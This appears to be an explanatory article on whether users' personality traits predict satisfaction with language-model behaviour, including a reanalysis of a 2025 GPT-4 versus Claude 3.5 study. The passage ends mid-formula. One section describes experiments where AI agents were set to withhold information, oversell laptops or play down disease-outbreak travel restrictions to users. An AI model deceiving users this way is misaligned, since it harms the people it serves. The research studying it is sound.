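# Do users' personality traits predict which language model behaviour satisfies them in multi-turn collaboration?

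## How personality, model behaviour and satisfaction are measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a user's instructions. People who use the same model for the same work often judge it differently, and some researchers think this is partly due to lasting differences in personality. If they are right, a personality questionnaire filled in beforehand should help predict which model, or which style of answering, will satisfy someone after they have worked with it for a while.

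Users can judge the same model very differently. In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected comments from students who had worked with either OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5. One GPT-4 user was pleased that it had completed every request, while another complained that chatbots understand the human mind poorly. One Claude 3.5 user found it hard to rely on for anything precise, while another described its accuracy as nearly perfect. Personality might explain these differences, but so might chance, since each student had a separate conversation and some conversations go badly. Most of the difficulties in this field begin with measuring personality, model behaviour and satisfaction well enough to separate the two explanations.

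### Traits and types

A personality trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and behaves. Psychologists usually describe traits with the Big Five, a model that grew out of studies of the words people use for one another's character. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, break the five down roughly as follows:

- Openness: intellectual curiosity, creative imagination, sensitivity to beauty.
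- Conscientiousness: organisation, productiveness, responsibility.
- Extraversion: sociability, assertiveness, energy.
- Agreeableness: compassion, respectfulness, trust.
- Neuroticism: anxiety, depression, volatile emotions. Many studies turn this scale round and report emotional stability instead.

Each trait is measured on a continuous scale, and most people score near the middle. Researchers ask people how much they agree with short statements, then average the answers for each trait. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) used the Mini-IPIP, a typical short form with 20 statements, four per trait, each rated from 1 to 5.

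Other studies sort people into types. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers developed in the 1940s from Carl Jung's ideas, classifies people by four pairs, giving 16 types: introversion or extraversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. David Keirsey later grouped the 16 types into four temperaments. He described Rationals (intuition with thinking) as analytical and strategic, Idealists (intuition with feeling) as imaginative and driven by values, Guardians (sensing with judging) as responsible and attentive to detail, and Artisans (sensing with perceiving) as adaptable and quick to act. The grouping doesn't depend on extraversion, so introverts and extraverts can have the same temperament.

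Many psychologists have a low opinion of Myers-Briggs types. Critics object that the questionnaire is unreliable, that its supposedly separate divisions overlap, and that it leaves out important parts of personality, such as neuroticism. Adam Grant, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has written that the traits it measures predict almost nothing about how happy someone will be in a given situation, and a study of satisfaction needs them to predict something similar. Much of the research supporting the test came from a centre with ties to the Myers-Briggs organisation and appeared in the centre's own journal. The underlying scales have some value because they overlap with Big Five traits (sensing versus intuition tracks openness, for instance). The bigger problem is that the test cuts each scale in two, and Keirsey's temperaments depend on the same cuts.

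Splitting a scale at the median distorts the differences between people. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with four people: A at the far left of the scale, B just left of the middle, C just right of it and D at the far right. The split treats A and B as identical and puts B and C in opposite groups, even though B and C were nearly the same.

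The loss has an exact size. Suppose a trait follows the normal bell curve and has some correlation with an outcome, where a correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Splitting the trait into two groups multiplies the correlation by

h / √(p × q),

where p and q are the shares of people on either side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For a cut at the median, p and q are both 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the factor is 0.798. A true correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.32. In a study of 50 people, as MacCallum and colleagues calculate, the chance of detecting the relationship drops from 84% to 63%, the same as if the researchers had thrown away 18 of their participants. Cuts away from the median cost more.

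In small samples, splitting a trait into types can also strengthen a result by chance. When MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.10, splitting the trait increased the observed correlation in 4,126 of them. So researchers can't conclude that types are real just because they give a stronger result than scales. The same article reviews simulations in which splitting produced false interactions, where one variable's effect appeared to depend on another when it did not. Randomly assigning models to people should largely prevent this error, because the model a person gets is then unrelated to their traits, but splitting still loses just as much information.

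Yunusov and colleagues chose Keirsey's temperaments, though they knew that the Big Five is more precise. They reasoned that four categories make it easy to recruit equal groups, and that covering every combination of Big Five trait levels would take an impractically large sample. However, a regression (fitting a line through everyone's scores) doesn't need people at every combination. It uses the continuous scale directly, and for a given trait it generally needs fewer people than a comparison of groups.

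### Unreliable questionnaires and weaker correlations

Even a full-length scale contains noise, because people misread statements, answer according to the day's mood, or can't decide between a 3 and a 4. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and it runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The usual estimate, Cronbach's alpha, depends on how consistently people answer the statements meant to measure one trait. For the Mini-IPIP, Rahman and Desai cite alphas of 0.65 to 0.77. Those are tolerable for a scale of four statements, and Mini-IPIP scores correlate at 0.85 to 0.93 with those from a 50-statement version.

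Noise in either measurement pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the trait measure × reliability of the outcome measure).

If the true correlation between a trait and satisfaction is 0.30, and the trait and satisfaction scales have reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.90, the expected observed correlation is 0.30 × √(0.65 × 0.90), or about 0.23. If the researchers then split the trait at the median, the expected correlation falls to about 0.18.

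These small changes in correlation greatly increase the required sample size. By the standard formula, a study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual 5% significance threshold. It needs about 147 for a correlation of 0.23 and about 232 for 0.18.

Sorting people into personality types causes the same sort of problem as using an unreliable scale. According to *Artificial Dichotomization*, a chapter of online statistics notes, splitting even a perfectly reliable scale into two groups adds measurement error, because the two-group scores no longer correlate perfectly with the original scores. If the original scores are normally distributed, that correlation is the 0.798 given above. Its square is 0.64, so in the formula, splitting a perfectly reliable scale at the median has about the same effect as using the least reliable Mini-IPIP scale.

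The formula describes what happens on average. In a small study, chance can push the observed correlation well above the true one as easily as below it, so we can't assume that a real effect was missed in every study with a null result.

### Two ways to vary a model's behaviour

Researchers also study personality as a property of the model. Wittig and colleagues observe that most research has looked at the tool's personality and comparatively little at the user's. Triantoro (2026), in *AIs have 'personalities'*, distinguishes the personality that developers design from the one that users perceive. Developers aim for different personalities. Anthropic gives Claude written principles that steer it towards careful, measured replies, xAI instructs its model Grok to be irreverent, and OpenAI tunes ChatGPT to be broadly helpful and agreeable. But users may perceive a model as cold even if its developers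 meant it to be neutral.

The simplest way to study the effect of differences in model behaviour is to give people different models, as Yunusov and colleagues did with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. This is realistic, since users face the same choice. But two models differ in many ways at once, including accuracy, length, tone and how they handle a vague request. If one sort of person prefers one model, the study cannot show which difference was responsible. The finding also may not hold for later versions, and both of these models have long since been superseded.

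The alternative is to give one model a prompted personality by instructing it to behave as if it had certain traits. Rahman and Desai did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each Big Five trait, they wrote a character description and style instructions at low, medium and high strength. Participants then planned a day in New York with a version that was low, medium or high on all five traits together. Using the same underlying model throughout rules out many other explanations for differences in ratings between versions. But because all five traits vary together, the study cannot attribute those differences to any one trait.

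To check whether the instructions worked, Rahman and Desai gave the model personality questionnaires under all 243 possible combinations of trait and strength. On the Mini-IPIP, 1,122 of the 1,215 trait scores fell in the intended band, and every miss was at medium strength. Work on this kind of test has expanded quickly. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), researchers there and their co-authors used a questionnaire framework to measure and shape the apparent personality of 18 models.

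There is serious doubt, however, about what such scores mean. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, use the standards psychologists apply to their own questionnaires to criticise Big Five tests of language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, wrote 300 questions based on things models do, rather than on human traits, and put them to 25 models. The answers still failed to predict behaviour. A model told that it is talkative will presumably describe itself as talkative on a test, which is weak evidence of how it will plan a trip. Rahman and Desai's separate instructions on style partly address this problem. Better evidence would be that people who read the conversations could tell the versions apart.

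### Rating a whole conversation

Satisfaction here means the user's own rating of the interaction, including how helpful the model seemed. It is separate from output quality, which is judged by someone else or checked against a correct answer.

After each task, Yunusov and colleagues asked participants a single question about how helpful the chatbot had been, rated from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (extremely helpful). The instructions were to answer based on "experience and satisfaction with the interaction", but the researchers also intended the rating to reflect success at the task. A 3 could therefore mean that the chatbot was pleasant but wrong, or that it was right but getting the answer took too much effort. Cronbach's alpha requires more than one question, so the reliability of this rating is unknown unless people answer the question again.

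Rahman and Desai used six short scales. Participants rated the model's perceived intelligence, likeability and human-likeness on five-point scales between opposite descriptions. They rated their enjoyment, trust and intention to use such a system again on seven-point scales. Asking several questions per scale reduces noise, and separate scales can identify users who trust a model without much liking it. Separate scales also make studies harder to compare, because one study's "helpfulness" and another's "likeability" may measure quite different things, and a trait that predicts one may not predict the other.

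These ratings all cover a conversation of several turns, whereas many evaluations of language models have people or software score a single reply. Everyone can judge the same text in a single-reply test, but in multi-turn collaboration the user responds to each answer and so shapes the conversation they later rate. Participants in the study by Yunusov and colleagues averaged 4.8 prompts and 11.2 minutes per task. Someone who gives blunt orders and someone who explains their feelings will soon be reading different replies from the same model. A trait can therefore affect satisfaction by changing what the person wants and by changing what they get. Separating these effects in a final rating would require the transcripts, or a further test in which people with different traits rate identical conversations.

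### Effect sizes and who gets compared with whom

Half a point is a larger share of a five-point scale than of a seven-point scale, so researchers often report Cohen's d to compare results across scales. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If one model averages 4.2 and another 3.8, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even a medium effect leaves considerable overlap between the groups. If ratings follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, a random user of the better-liked model gives a higher rating than a random user of the other only about 64% of the time.

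The choice of standard deviation and the sample size can both make d misleading. Averaging each person's ratings over several tasks smooths out their ups and downs, which shrinks the standard deviation and increases d even though the gap in points has not changed. Small samples make d imprecise. With 20 people in each group, an observed d of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from about −0.1 to 1.1. With 50 in each, the interval is 0.1 to 0.9.

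In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one model, or one version of it, and researchers compare results across participants. Yunusov and colleagues and Rahman and Desai both used this design. It prevents participants' opinions of one version from affecting their opinions of the next, and it gives them no chance to practise the task. But some people give fives freely and others almost never do, and these differences add noise to the comparison.

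In a within-subjects design, every participant uses both models, ideally in random order and on comparable tasks. A generous rater is generous to both, so the habit cancels out when the models are compared, and the study usually needs fewer people. The drawback is that participants get tired, learn as they go, and judge the second model against the first.

A within-subjects design can also show which model an individual prefers, because each participant uses both. A between-subjects study can find that Idealists who used one model were more satisfied than Idealists who used another, but not which model any one of them would prefer. Participants probably need to compare the models more than once, since a single comparison may only reflect which conversation happened to go well.

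## Liking AI in general versus preferring one kind of behaviour

Personality could affect how people rate language models in two ways. Extraverts might give higher ratings than introverts whichever model they use, because they like chatbots more. Or extraverts might prefer a talkative model and introverts a terse one. Giving people different models makes sense only if their preferences differ, but most of the published evidence is about liking AI in general.

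### Main effects, interactions and crossovers

Both claims fit into one regression equation:

rating = a + b·trait + c·behaviour + d·(trait × behaviour).

Suppose trait is 0 for introverts and 1 for extraverts, and behaviour is 0 for a concise style and 1 for a chatty one. Then a is the average rating introverts give the concise style, and b is how much higher extraverts rate it. Introverts prefer the chatty style by c, and extraverts prefer it by c + d. If d is zero, both groups have the same preference, and b is a main effect of the trait because extraverts rate both styles higher by b (or lower, if b is negative). Otherwise, there is a trait-by-behaviour interaction.

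These invented averages on a five-point scale show three possible results:

| Case | Introverts, concise | Introverts, chatty | Extraverts, concise | Extraverts, chatty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Interaction, same winner | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Crossover | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

With main effects only (b = 0.6, c = 0.4, d = 0), extraverts rate both styles 0.6 higher than introverts do, and everyone prefers the chatty style by 0.4. Personality helps predict a user's rating but doesn't help choose their style. In the same-winner case (b = −0.2, c = 0.2, d = 0.6), extraverts prefer the chatty style by 0.8 and introverts by only 0.2. Personality predicts how much the style matters to someone, but the chatty style is still best for both groups. The best style differs between the groups only in the crossover case (b = 0, c = −0.3, d = 0.6), where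 introverts prefer the concise style by 0.3 and extraverts prefer the chatty one by 0.3.

The interaction, d, is 0.6 in both the crossover and same-winner cases, so a statistically significant d can't show that different users have different best models. Researchers also need to show that c and c + d have opposite signs. If they measure the trait on a continuous scale, the preference is c + d × trait, which changes sign at a trait score of −c/d. On a scale from 0 to 1, that score is 0.5 in the crossover case and −0.33, which is off the scale, in the same-winner case. Even if the score is on the scale, the change of sign matters little if almost all users score on one side of it.

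A rating scale's upper limit can also create an apparent interaction between personality and style. If extraverts already rate the concise style 4.8 out of 5, they have almost no room to rate the chatty style higher, so introverts will seem to care more about style. The limit can hide a preference this way, but it can't easily explain results in which the two groups prefer opposite styles.

Education researchers have faced the same question about learning styles, the idea that, for example, some students learn best from pictures and others from words. In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) argued that only a crossover could justify teaching the groups differently, though they conceded that sorting students might still be worthwhile if a method helped one group and had no effect on the other. In an enormous literature, they found one study that arguably met their standard,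 and it excluded outlying scores without explanation.

Pashler and colleagues also warned that lines can cross on a graph without a crossover in the relevant sense. If we plot the same-winner case with style on the horizontal axis and a line for each group, the lines cross, because introverts rate the concise style higher than extraverts do and extraverts rate the chatty style higher than introverts do. If we instead put personality on the horizontal axis and draw a line for each style, the lines don't cross, because both groups prefer the chatty style.

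Researchers often find a preference in one group and nothing clear in the other. Jones's *How introverted or extroverted you are may influence how you use AI* describes a 2026 experiment in which extraverts felt closer to an AI that used extraverted language. The researchers found no equivalent preference among introverts for an introverted AI, and suggested that introversion may be hard to convey in a short text conversation. This result may be an interaction, but nobody has shown that it is a crossover.

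Establishing a crossover also takes many people. Suppose researchers divide N people equally among the four combinations of group and style, and individual ratings have standard deviation s. The estimated average difference between the styles then has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2s/√N. The standard error of d is twice as large, 4s/√N, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average difference of the same size. If s is 0.8, an 80% chance of detecting the interaction in the crossover case requires about 220 people. An 80% chance of detecting each group's own preference requires about 450, and even then the chance of detecting both is only 64%.

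### Twelve studies of liking and using AI

Wittig and colleagues reviewed research on how users' personality relates to their opinions of tools based on language models. They included twelve peer-reviewed studies, none about software development, which they found by searching databases, asking AI search tools for suggestions, screening 7,854 papers from leading conferences and journals, and following citations. They excluded studies of only the tool's personality or only its match with the user's, so the review is mostly about whether some people like or use AI more than others.

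Almost every study that measured the Big Five found an association with at least one trait. The directions depend on the trait and on what the researchers asked about:

| Higher scores on | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Finds AI more useful; uses it more | Prefers traditional tools |
| Conscientiousness | Finds AI more useful and easier to use | Uses it less |
| Extraversion | Finds AI easier to use; prefers it to traditional tools | Finds its advice less useful |
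| Agreeableness | Finds AI more useful; likes its advice and intends to follow it | Uses it less; has more ethical concerns |
| Neuroticism | Sees more effect on learning; has fewer concerns | Finds AI less useful and harder to use; uses it less |

Some of these results are easy to reconcile. A conscientious student may well find ChatGPT useful and still prefer to write their own essays. But finding at least one association in nearly every study is weak evidence. If a study runs independent tests of five traits against four outcomes, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even when personality has no effect. Journals may also favour positive findings. Wittig and colleagues accept this, and conclude that their review shows that associations occur but not how strong they are.

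The reported effects vary in strength. In a study of advice written by a language model, Wester and colleagues explained only 11% to 14% of the variation in their outcomes, according to the review. Another of the twelve studies found correlations of 0.56 to 0.71 between extraversion and attitudes to ChatGPT, which would mean this trait explained 31% to 50% of the variation. Correlations that high between a broad trait and an attitude are unusual, and I'd want to see them in a second sample before relying on them.

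De Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2024), in *Personality and acceptance as predictors of ChatGPT use*, ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, asking how often they used ChatGPT, from 1 (never) to 7 (every day). The second survey, in March 2024, included a 44-statement Big Five questionnaire. Use correlated with openness at 0.18, extraversion at 0.11 and neuroticism at −0.09, while the correlations for conscientiousness and agreeableness were 0.05 or below.

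Part of this reflects the respondents' country and age. In the first survey, British respondents averaged 40 years old and South Africans 29, and the British rated ChatGPT's effectiveness almost one standard deviation lower. A trait that also differs between countries will correlate with use even if it makes no difference within any of them. When de Winter and colleagues controlled for age, gender, education and country, the correlations fell to 0.12 for openness, 0.09 for extraversion and −0.05 for neuroticism.

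In this study's second survey, openness and extraversion both remain significant after such controls, but their effects are very small. With almost 2,000 people, a correlation of 0.074 is enough to be significant at the 0.1% level. Openness accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in use (0.12 squared). Wittig and colleagues write that the study's Big Five effects largely disappear after these controls and list all five traits as non-significant, which goes too far for the second survey.

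Frequency of use is also a poor measure of satisfaction, since people's jobs may require them to use a chatbot daily. But in the survey, people who used ChatGPT more also used rivals such as Bing Chat and Google Bard more, with a correlation of 0.49. This hints at a liking for AI in general, because if people differed mainly in which chatbot suited them, heavy use of one would tend to displace the others.

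A survey about a single assistant can't separate a general liking for AI from a preference for that assistant's style, however large the sample. Suppose the crossover case is true and everyone uses the chatty style. Extraverts will average 3.8 and introverts 3.2, and a researcher will conclude that extraverts like AI more. But both groups would have given the concise style an average of 3.5. The survey measures only the gap under the chatty style, which is b + d, and can't estimate b and d separately.

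### A small survey of developers

Wittig and colleagues' own survey has the same limitation, because developers answered questions about the tools they already had, mainly ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. In early 2025, 29 developers at three companies completed it, and 11 of them answered again a year later. The researchers used all five traits together to predict separate scores for positive experiences at work, negative experiences at work and private use. In the first wave, developers also recalled what they had expected from the tools, and these expectations were not associated with any trait.

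The results for agreeableness seem to change direction between 2025 and 2026, but they don't clearly establish a reversal. Each extra point of agreeableness was associated with 0.58 more points of negative experience in 2025 and 0.68 more points of positive experience in 2026. These are separate scores, and a developer can be high on both. The coefficient for negative experience fell from 0.58 to −0.93, but the 2026 estimate has a standard error of 0.64 and is compatible with no effect.

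Much of the change may come from who replied. When Wittig and colleagues reanalysed the 2025 answers of only the 11 developers who came back, the original association with negative experiences disappeared (coefficient −0.19, far from significant), even though no one's answers had changed. That association had mostly concerned developers who felt underprepared to use the tools, and their complaint is as much about training as about a model's behaviour.

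Extraversion was more consistent, with extraverted developers reporting better experiences of private use in both 2025 (a coefficient of 0.34) and 2026 (0.46). But both analyses include the same 11 people, so the second result is closer to a few people giving stable answers than to a replication in a new sample.

Samples this small can reliably detect only very strong relationships. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a single correlation of about 0.50 with 29 people, or about 0.76 with 11. A regression that uses five traits at once can also fit each extra trait to noise. Five irrelevant traits would explain, on average, 18% of the variation among 29 people and 50% among 11. The 2025 models for private use and negative experiences explained 20% and 25%, and neither was significant overall. The 2026 model for private use explained 93%, which is very unlikely to hold for other developers.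 Wittig and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it is best used as a source of hypotheses.

### Experiments that vary the AI

To estimate d, researchers have to vary the AI's behaviour as well as measure the user's traits. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did both in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, with 290 people and AI agents whose goals partly conflicted with theirs. In two scenarios, participants negotiated their salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In three others, the AI had a reason to withhold information. In one of these, the AI was a shopping assistant instructed to sell expensive laptops to a customer who needed only a mid-range one.

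Participants first answered 20 questions about their extraversion and agreeableness, then had a conversation of up to 20 turns. The researchers varied five attributes of the AI: transparency (whether it sometimes showed its reasoning), warmth, expertise, adaptability, and theory of mind (how well it inferred and responded to the user's beliefs and intentions). One version was high in all five, and each of the others was low in just one.

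Cohen and colleagues also ran the scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the human, instructed to be high or low in each trait. They report 2,000 simulated conversations, but ten for each combination of five scenarios, five AI settings and four personality profiles would total 1,000.

Personality mattered most in the simulated negotiations. When the stakes were high, simulated extraverts made more deals and scored more points, while simulated agreeable users did worse on both. With real people, the AI's attributes, especially transparency, had the strongest effects in all five scenarios. Extraversion still had moderate effects. Extraverts scored more points in the negotiations, but extraversion had negative effects across most kinds of measure in a scenario where the AI had a motive to play down travel restrictions during a disease outbreak.

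Real and simulated users also differed in their response to transparency. In the laptop scenario, a language model scored the transcripts for truthfulness. Transparency lowered this score in the simulations and raised it with real customers, yet the customers themselves thought the transparent AI was less truthful.

One likely reason for the gap is that the simulated users had exaggerated personalities. The prompt for an introvert described someone who avoids social interaction and may seem distant, whereas most people are near the middle of the introversion-extraversion scale. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which effects were two to three times as large in simulated participants as in real ones.

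The comparison between personality and AI attributes is less reliable than it sounds, because few participants were low in agreeableness. The researchers divided participants at the middle of the scale, which put 265 in the high group and only 25 in the low group. Comparing these groups is about as precise as comparing two equal groups in a study of 91 people. In the travel scenario, only two participants were low in agreeableness, fewer than the number of AI versions. We can therefore conclude very little from the weak effects of agreeableness. The result for extraversion deserves more weight, since 118 participants were high and 172 low.

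The groups for each AI version were small too. Cohen and colleagues calculated that they needed 8 to 13 people per group to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5), but an ordinary comparison of two separate groups needs about 64 in each. Their method gives no significance tests, so a "stronger" effect is one with a larger estimated weight. They report separate weights for each trait and each AI attribute (b and c in the regression), so even this experiment doesn't show whether people with different traits preferred different versions of the AI.

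The best style may also depend on the task. Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026), in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, gave 26 people, mostly young men with a background in computing, extraverted, conscientious and neutral versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each participant planned a holiday in Turkey, chose a smartphone and checked claims about a detox diet, using a different version for each task.

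No style was best overall. The strongest effect was an interaction between style and task. People's trust in each style and their willingness to delegate to it depended on what they were doing. The study had only 78 conversations across nine combinations of style and task, so the details are uncertain. Each person also used each style on a different task, which makes it hard to tell whether they liked the style itself or liked it for that task. If preferences shift this much between tasks, a crossover between introverts and extraverts in holiday planning may not appear when the same people check medical claims.

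## The 2025 study of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 with 32 students

The best-known evidence that the best model depends on the user comes from Yunusov and colleagues, who presented it at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. They concluded that Rationals strongly preferred GPT-4 and Idealists preferred Claude 3.5, which would be a crossover interaction. Their averages point that way, but each comes from only four students, and the published effect sizes don't measure how much those students differed from one another.

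### Four students for each combination

Yunusov and colleagues recruited 32 university students through mailing lists and direct outreach, choosing eight of each Keirsey temperament. In each group of eight, four used GPT-4 and four used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through a website that looked the same with either model. Because the students didn't know which model they had, their opinions of OpenAI or Anthropic can't explain the results. The researchers put the tasks in random order but don't say whether they also assigned the models at random.

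Each student completed four tasks in person, under supervision:

- **Data analysis.** Given a spreadsheet of 500 invented student loan records, count the men under 29 who applied for car loans, and the students with less than $500 in their checking accounts.
- **Creative writing.** Write a birthday poem for your mother and a short song about a magical device that solves a problem in your field.
- **Writing assistance.** Draft an email to a professor about being overwhelmed during midterms, then improve it with the chatbot while keeping it recognisably your own.
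- **Information retrieval.** Work out the name and region of a lost city that vanished from the records between 1000 and 1500 AD, and why it disappeared.

Students could send as many messages as they liked and rated the chatbot's helpfulness from 1 to 5 after each task. The study produced 128 ratings, 16 for each combination of temperament and model.

### Ratings by temperament and task

The paper's appendix gives the average rating for each task. In this table, the first number in each pair is for GPT-4 and the second is for Claude 3.5. The averages in the last row and last column can be calculated from the other numbers.

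| Temperament | Data analysis | Creative writing | Writing assistance | Information retrieval | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.75 / 2.75 | 4.50 / 4.00 | 4.00 / 4.00 | 5.00 / 3.50 | 4.31 / 3.56 |
| Idealist | 2.75 / 4.25 | 3.75 / 4.50 | 3.50 / 4.25 | 4.50 / 4.50 | 3.63 / 4.38 |
| Guardian | 3.50 / 1.75 | 4.25 / 4.25 | 4.25 / 4.25 | 3.25 / 4.25 | 3.81 / 3.63 |
| Artisan | 3.75 / 3.25 | 3.75 / 3.50 | 3.25 / 3.50 | 4.00 / 4.00 | 3.69 / 3.56 |
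| Everyone | 3.44 / 3.00 | 4.06 / 4.06 | 3.75 / 4.00 | 4.19 / 4.06 | 3.86 / 3.78 |

Rationals rated GPT-4 higher than Claude 3.5 by 0.75 points, and Idealists rated Claude 3.5 higher by the same amount. Guardians and Artisans rated GPT-4 slightly higher, by 0.19 and 0.13 points. The Rational and Idealist gaps cancel out, so the two models' overall ratings are almost equal.

The main lesson Yunusov and colleagues draw for evaluation is that overall averages can hide differences between users. The two models looked equally helpful overall, but Rationals did better with one and Idealists with the other. This reasoning is sound if the gaps between temperaments are real, but chance would produce a similar pattern. Even if temperament made no difference and the models were equally good, the averages for groups of four students would still differ, some favouring GPT-4 and some Claude 3.5, and these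 differences would tend to cancel out overall. The near tie between the overall averages also has a margin of error of roughly half a point either way.

No student used both models, so "Rationals preferred GPT-4" means only that four Rationals who used GPT-4 gave higher ratings than four other Rationals who used Claude 3.5.

### The largest gaps came from two tasks

Of the 16 comparisons in the table (four temperaments on four tasks), five are exact ties and five show a gap of a point or more. All five large gaps are in data analysis and information retrieval, the two tasks that Yunusov and colleagues designed to have correct answers. With four students in a group, one student giving a 1 instead of a 5 changes the group's average by a full point. So a few conversations in which the chatbot got the answer wrong could explain much of the pattern.

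In data analysis, success depended partly on how students wrote their prompts. Students who got correct answers wrote an average of 122 words, against 322 for the others, whose prompts often included large parts of the spreadsheet. The paper includes one conversation of each kind. In the first, a student listed the column names and asked for a spreadsheet formula. The formula searched for "Car Loan" and "Male", but the sample records use "Car" and "M", so the student presumably had to correct it before it would count anybody. In the second, a student pasted in the records and asked about men under 19 instead of 29. The reply used the right age anyway, but its answer to the second question counted only education loans, which the student hadn't asked for.

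Spreadsheet skills may matter more here than temperament or the choice of model. Yunusov and colleagues don't break down prompt length or correct answers by temperament, so we can't tell whether the four Idealists with GPT-4, who gave it 2.75 for data analysis, disliked its manner or got wrong answers more often. Either personality or inexperience with spreadsheets could have led them to write longer prompts.

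Results for single tasks are unstable, as the Guardians' ratings show. They rated GPT-4 higher by 1.75 points in data analysis and Claude 3.5 higher by one point in information retrieval. Yunusov and colleagues describe this as a task-dependent preference. But each comparison is between two groups of four people, and individual ratings vary so widely that the margin of error is about 1.5 points. Of the 16 comparisons, only the Guardians' gap in data analysis exceeds that margin, and we should expect about one to do so by chance.

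### The students' comments

Yunusov and colleagues also collected written comments and used a language model called BERT-Base-Multilingual-Uncased-Sentiment to score how positive they were, from 1 to 5. Rationals' comments averaged 4 for GPT-4 and 2.5 for Claude 3.5, while Idealists' averaged 2.75 and 3.5. Both results agree with the helpfulness ratings.

The other two temperaments, Guardians and Artisans, gave GPT-4 slightly higher ratings, but their comments were more positive about Claude 3.5 (4 against 3 for Guardians, 3 against 2.5 for Artisans). The paper's claim that the sentiment analysis confirmed the patterns therefore holds for only two of the four temperaments. Even for those two, the comments came from the same students as the ratings, so they are evidence that these students meant their ratings, but they can't show that other Rationals or Idealists would feel the same way.

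From the comments, the researchers suggested that temperaments also judge the models by different criteria, with Rationals caring about precision and getting the task done, and Idealists about being understood and about accuracy in a more holistic sense. But they print only one comment for each combination of these two temperaments and the models, and the Idealist who liked Claude 3.5 praised its near-perfect accuracy, which a Rational might equally have done.

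### Where the published effect sizes come from

Yunusov and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 1.44 for the Idealists' preference and 1.31 for the Rationals'. Both are large if the standard deviation used to calculate them measures how much students' ratings vary. The researchers don't state which standard deviation they used, but treating the four task averages as the ratings of four people reproduces both values exactly.

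For Idealists, the task averages were 2.75, 3.75, 3.50 and 4.50 with GPT-4, which have a standard deviation of 0.722. With Claude 3.5 they were 4.25, 4.50, 4.25 and 4.50, which have a standard deviation of 0.144. Then

d = 0.75 / √((0.722² + 0.144²) / 2) = 0.75 / 0.520 = 1.44.

For Rationals, the same calculation uses standard deviations of 0.554 and 0.591:

d = 0.75 / √((0.554² + 0.591²) / 2) = 0.75 / 0.573 = 1.31.

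These standard deviations measure how much the tasks differed in average rating, and disagreement between students doesn't affect them. If two of the Idealists with Claude 3.5 had loved it and two had hated it, but the average for each task had stayed the same, the published d would still be 1.44. It would change if the researchers had picked a different set of tasks. Much of the Idealists' large d comes from Claude 3.5 happening to get nearly the same average on all four tasks.

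The appendix also gives the standard deviation of the individual ratings for each task. Combining them (squaring the eight values for each temperament, averaging, and taking the square root) gives 0.89 for Idealists and 1.26 for Rationals. The effect sizes are then

- Idealists: 0.75 / 0.89 = 0.85 (0.845 before rounding)
- Rationals: 0.75 / 1.26 = 0.60.

These values are smaller, though not obviously small. It would arguably be better to average each student's four ratings first and then measure how much those averages vary between students, which would give larger values. For example, if one person's ratings on different tasks correlate at 0.3, d would be about 1.2 for Idealists and 0.9 for Rationals. The published values may therefore not be far from the right size, even though they were calculated incorrectly. However, no way of calculating d makes up for having four people in each group.

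The precision of each preference depends on how similar one person's ratings are across tasks, which the paper doesn't report. If a student's four ratings are unrelated, they are almost as informative as ratings from four different students. If generous students are generous every time, they are worth less. These are approximate 95% confidence intervals for the two preferences, in points:

| | Ratings unrelated | Ratings correlate at 0.3 |
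|---|---|---|
| Idealists' preference for Claude 3.5 | 0.1 to 1.4 | −0.1 to 1.6 |
| Rationals' preference for GPT-4 | −0.1 to 1.6 | −0.5 to 2.0 |

Three of the four intervals include zero. All four are slightly too narrow because the calculation assumes the standard deviations are known, when they are estimates from a few people.

### A fairer test

The claim is mainly that Rationals and Idealists differ from each other, so testing each temperament separately is a harsh test of it. Rationals preferred GPT-4 by 0.75 points and Idealists preferred Claude 3.5 by the same amount, a difference of 1.5 points between the groups, which is more than a third of the scale's range. The difference has the same direction on all four tasks, from 0.75 points in writing assistance to 2.5 in data analysis, but these results aren't independent because the same 16 students did every task.

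Yunusov and colleagues call the preferences significant, but they report no p-values and no test of the interaction. In the checklist that accompanies the paper, they list means and standard deviations as their statistics. We can still work out roughly how precise the contrast is. It combines four averages, each based on four ratings from each of four students, so its standard error is

s × √((1 + 3r) / 4),

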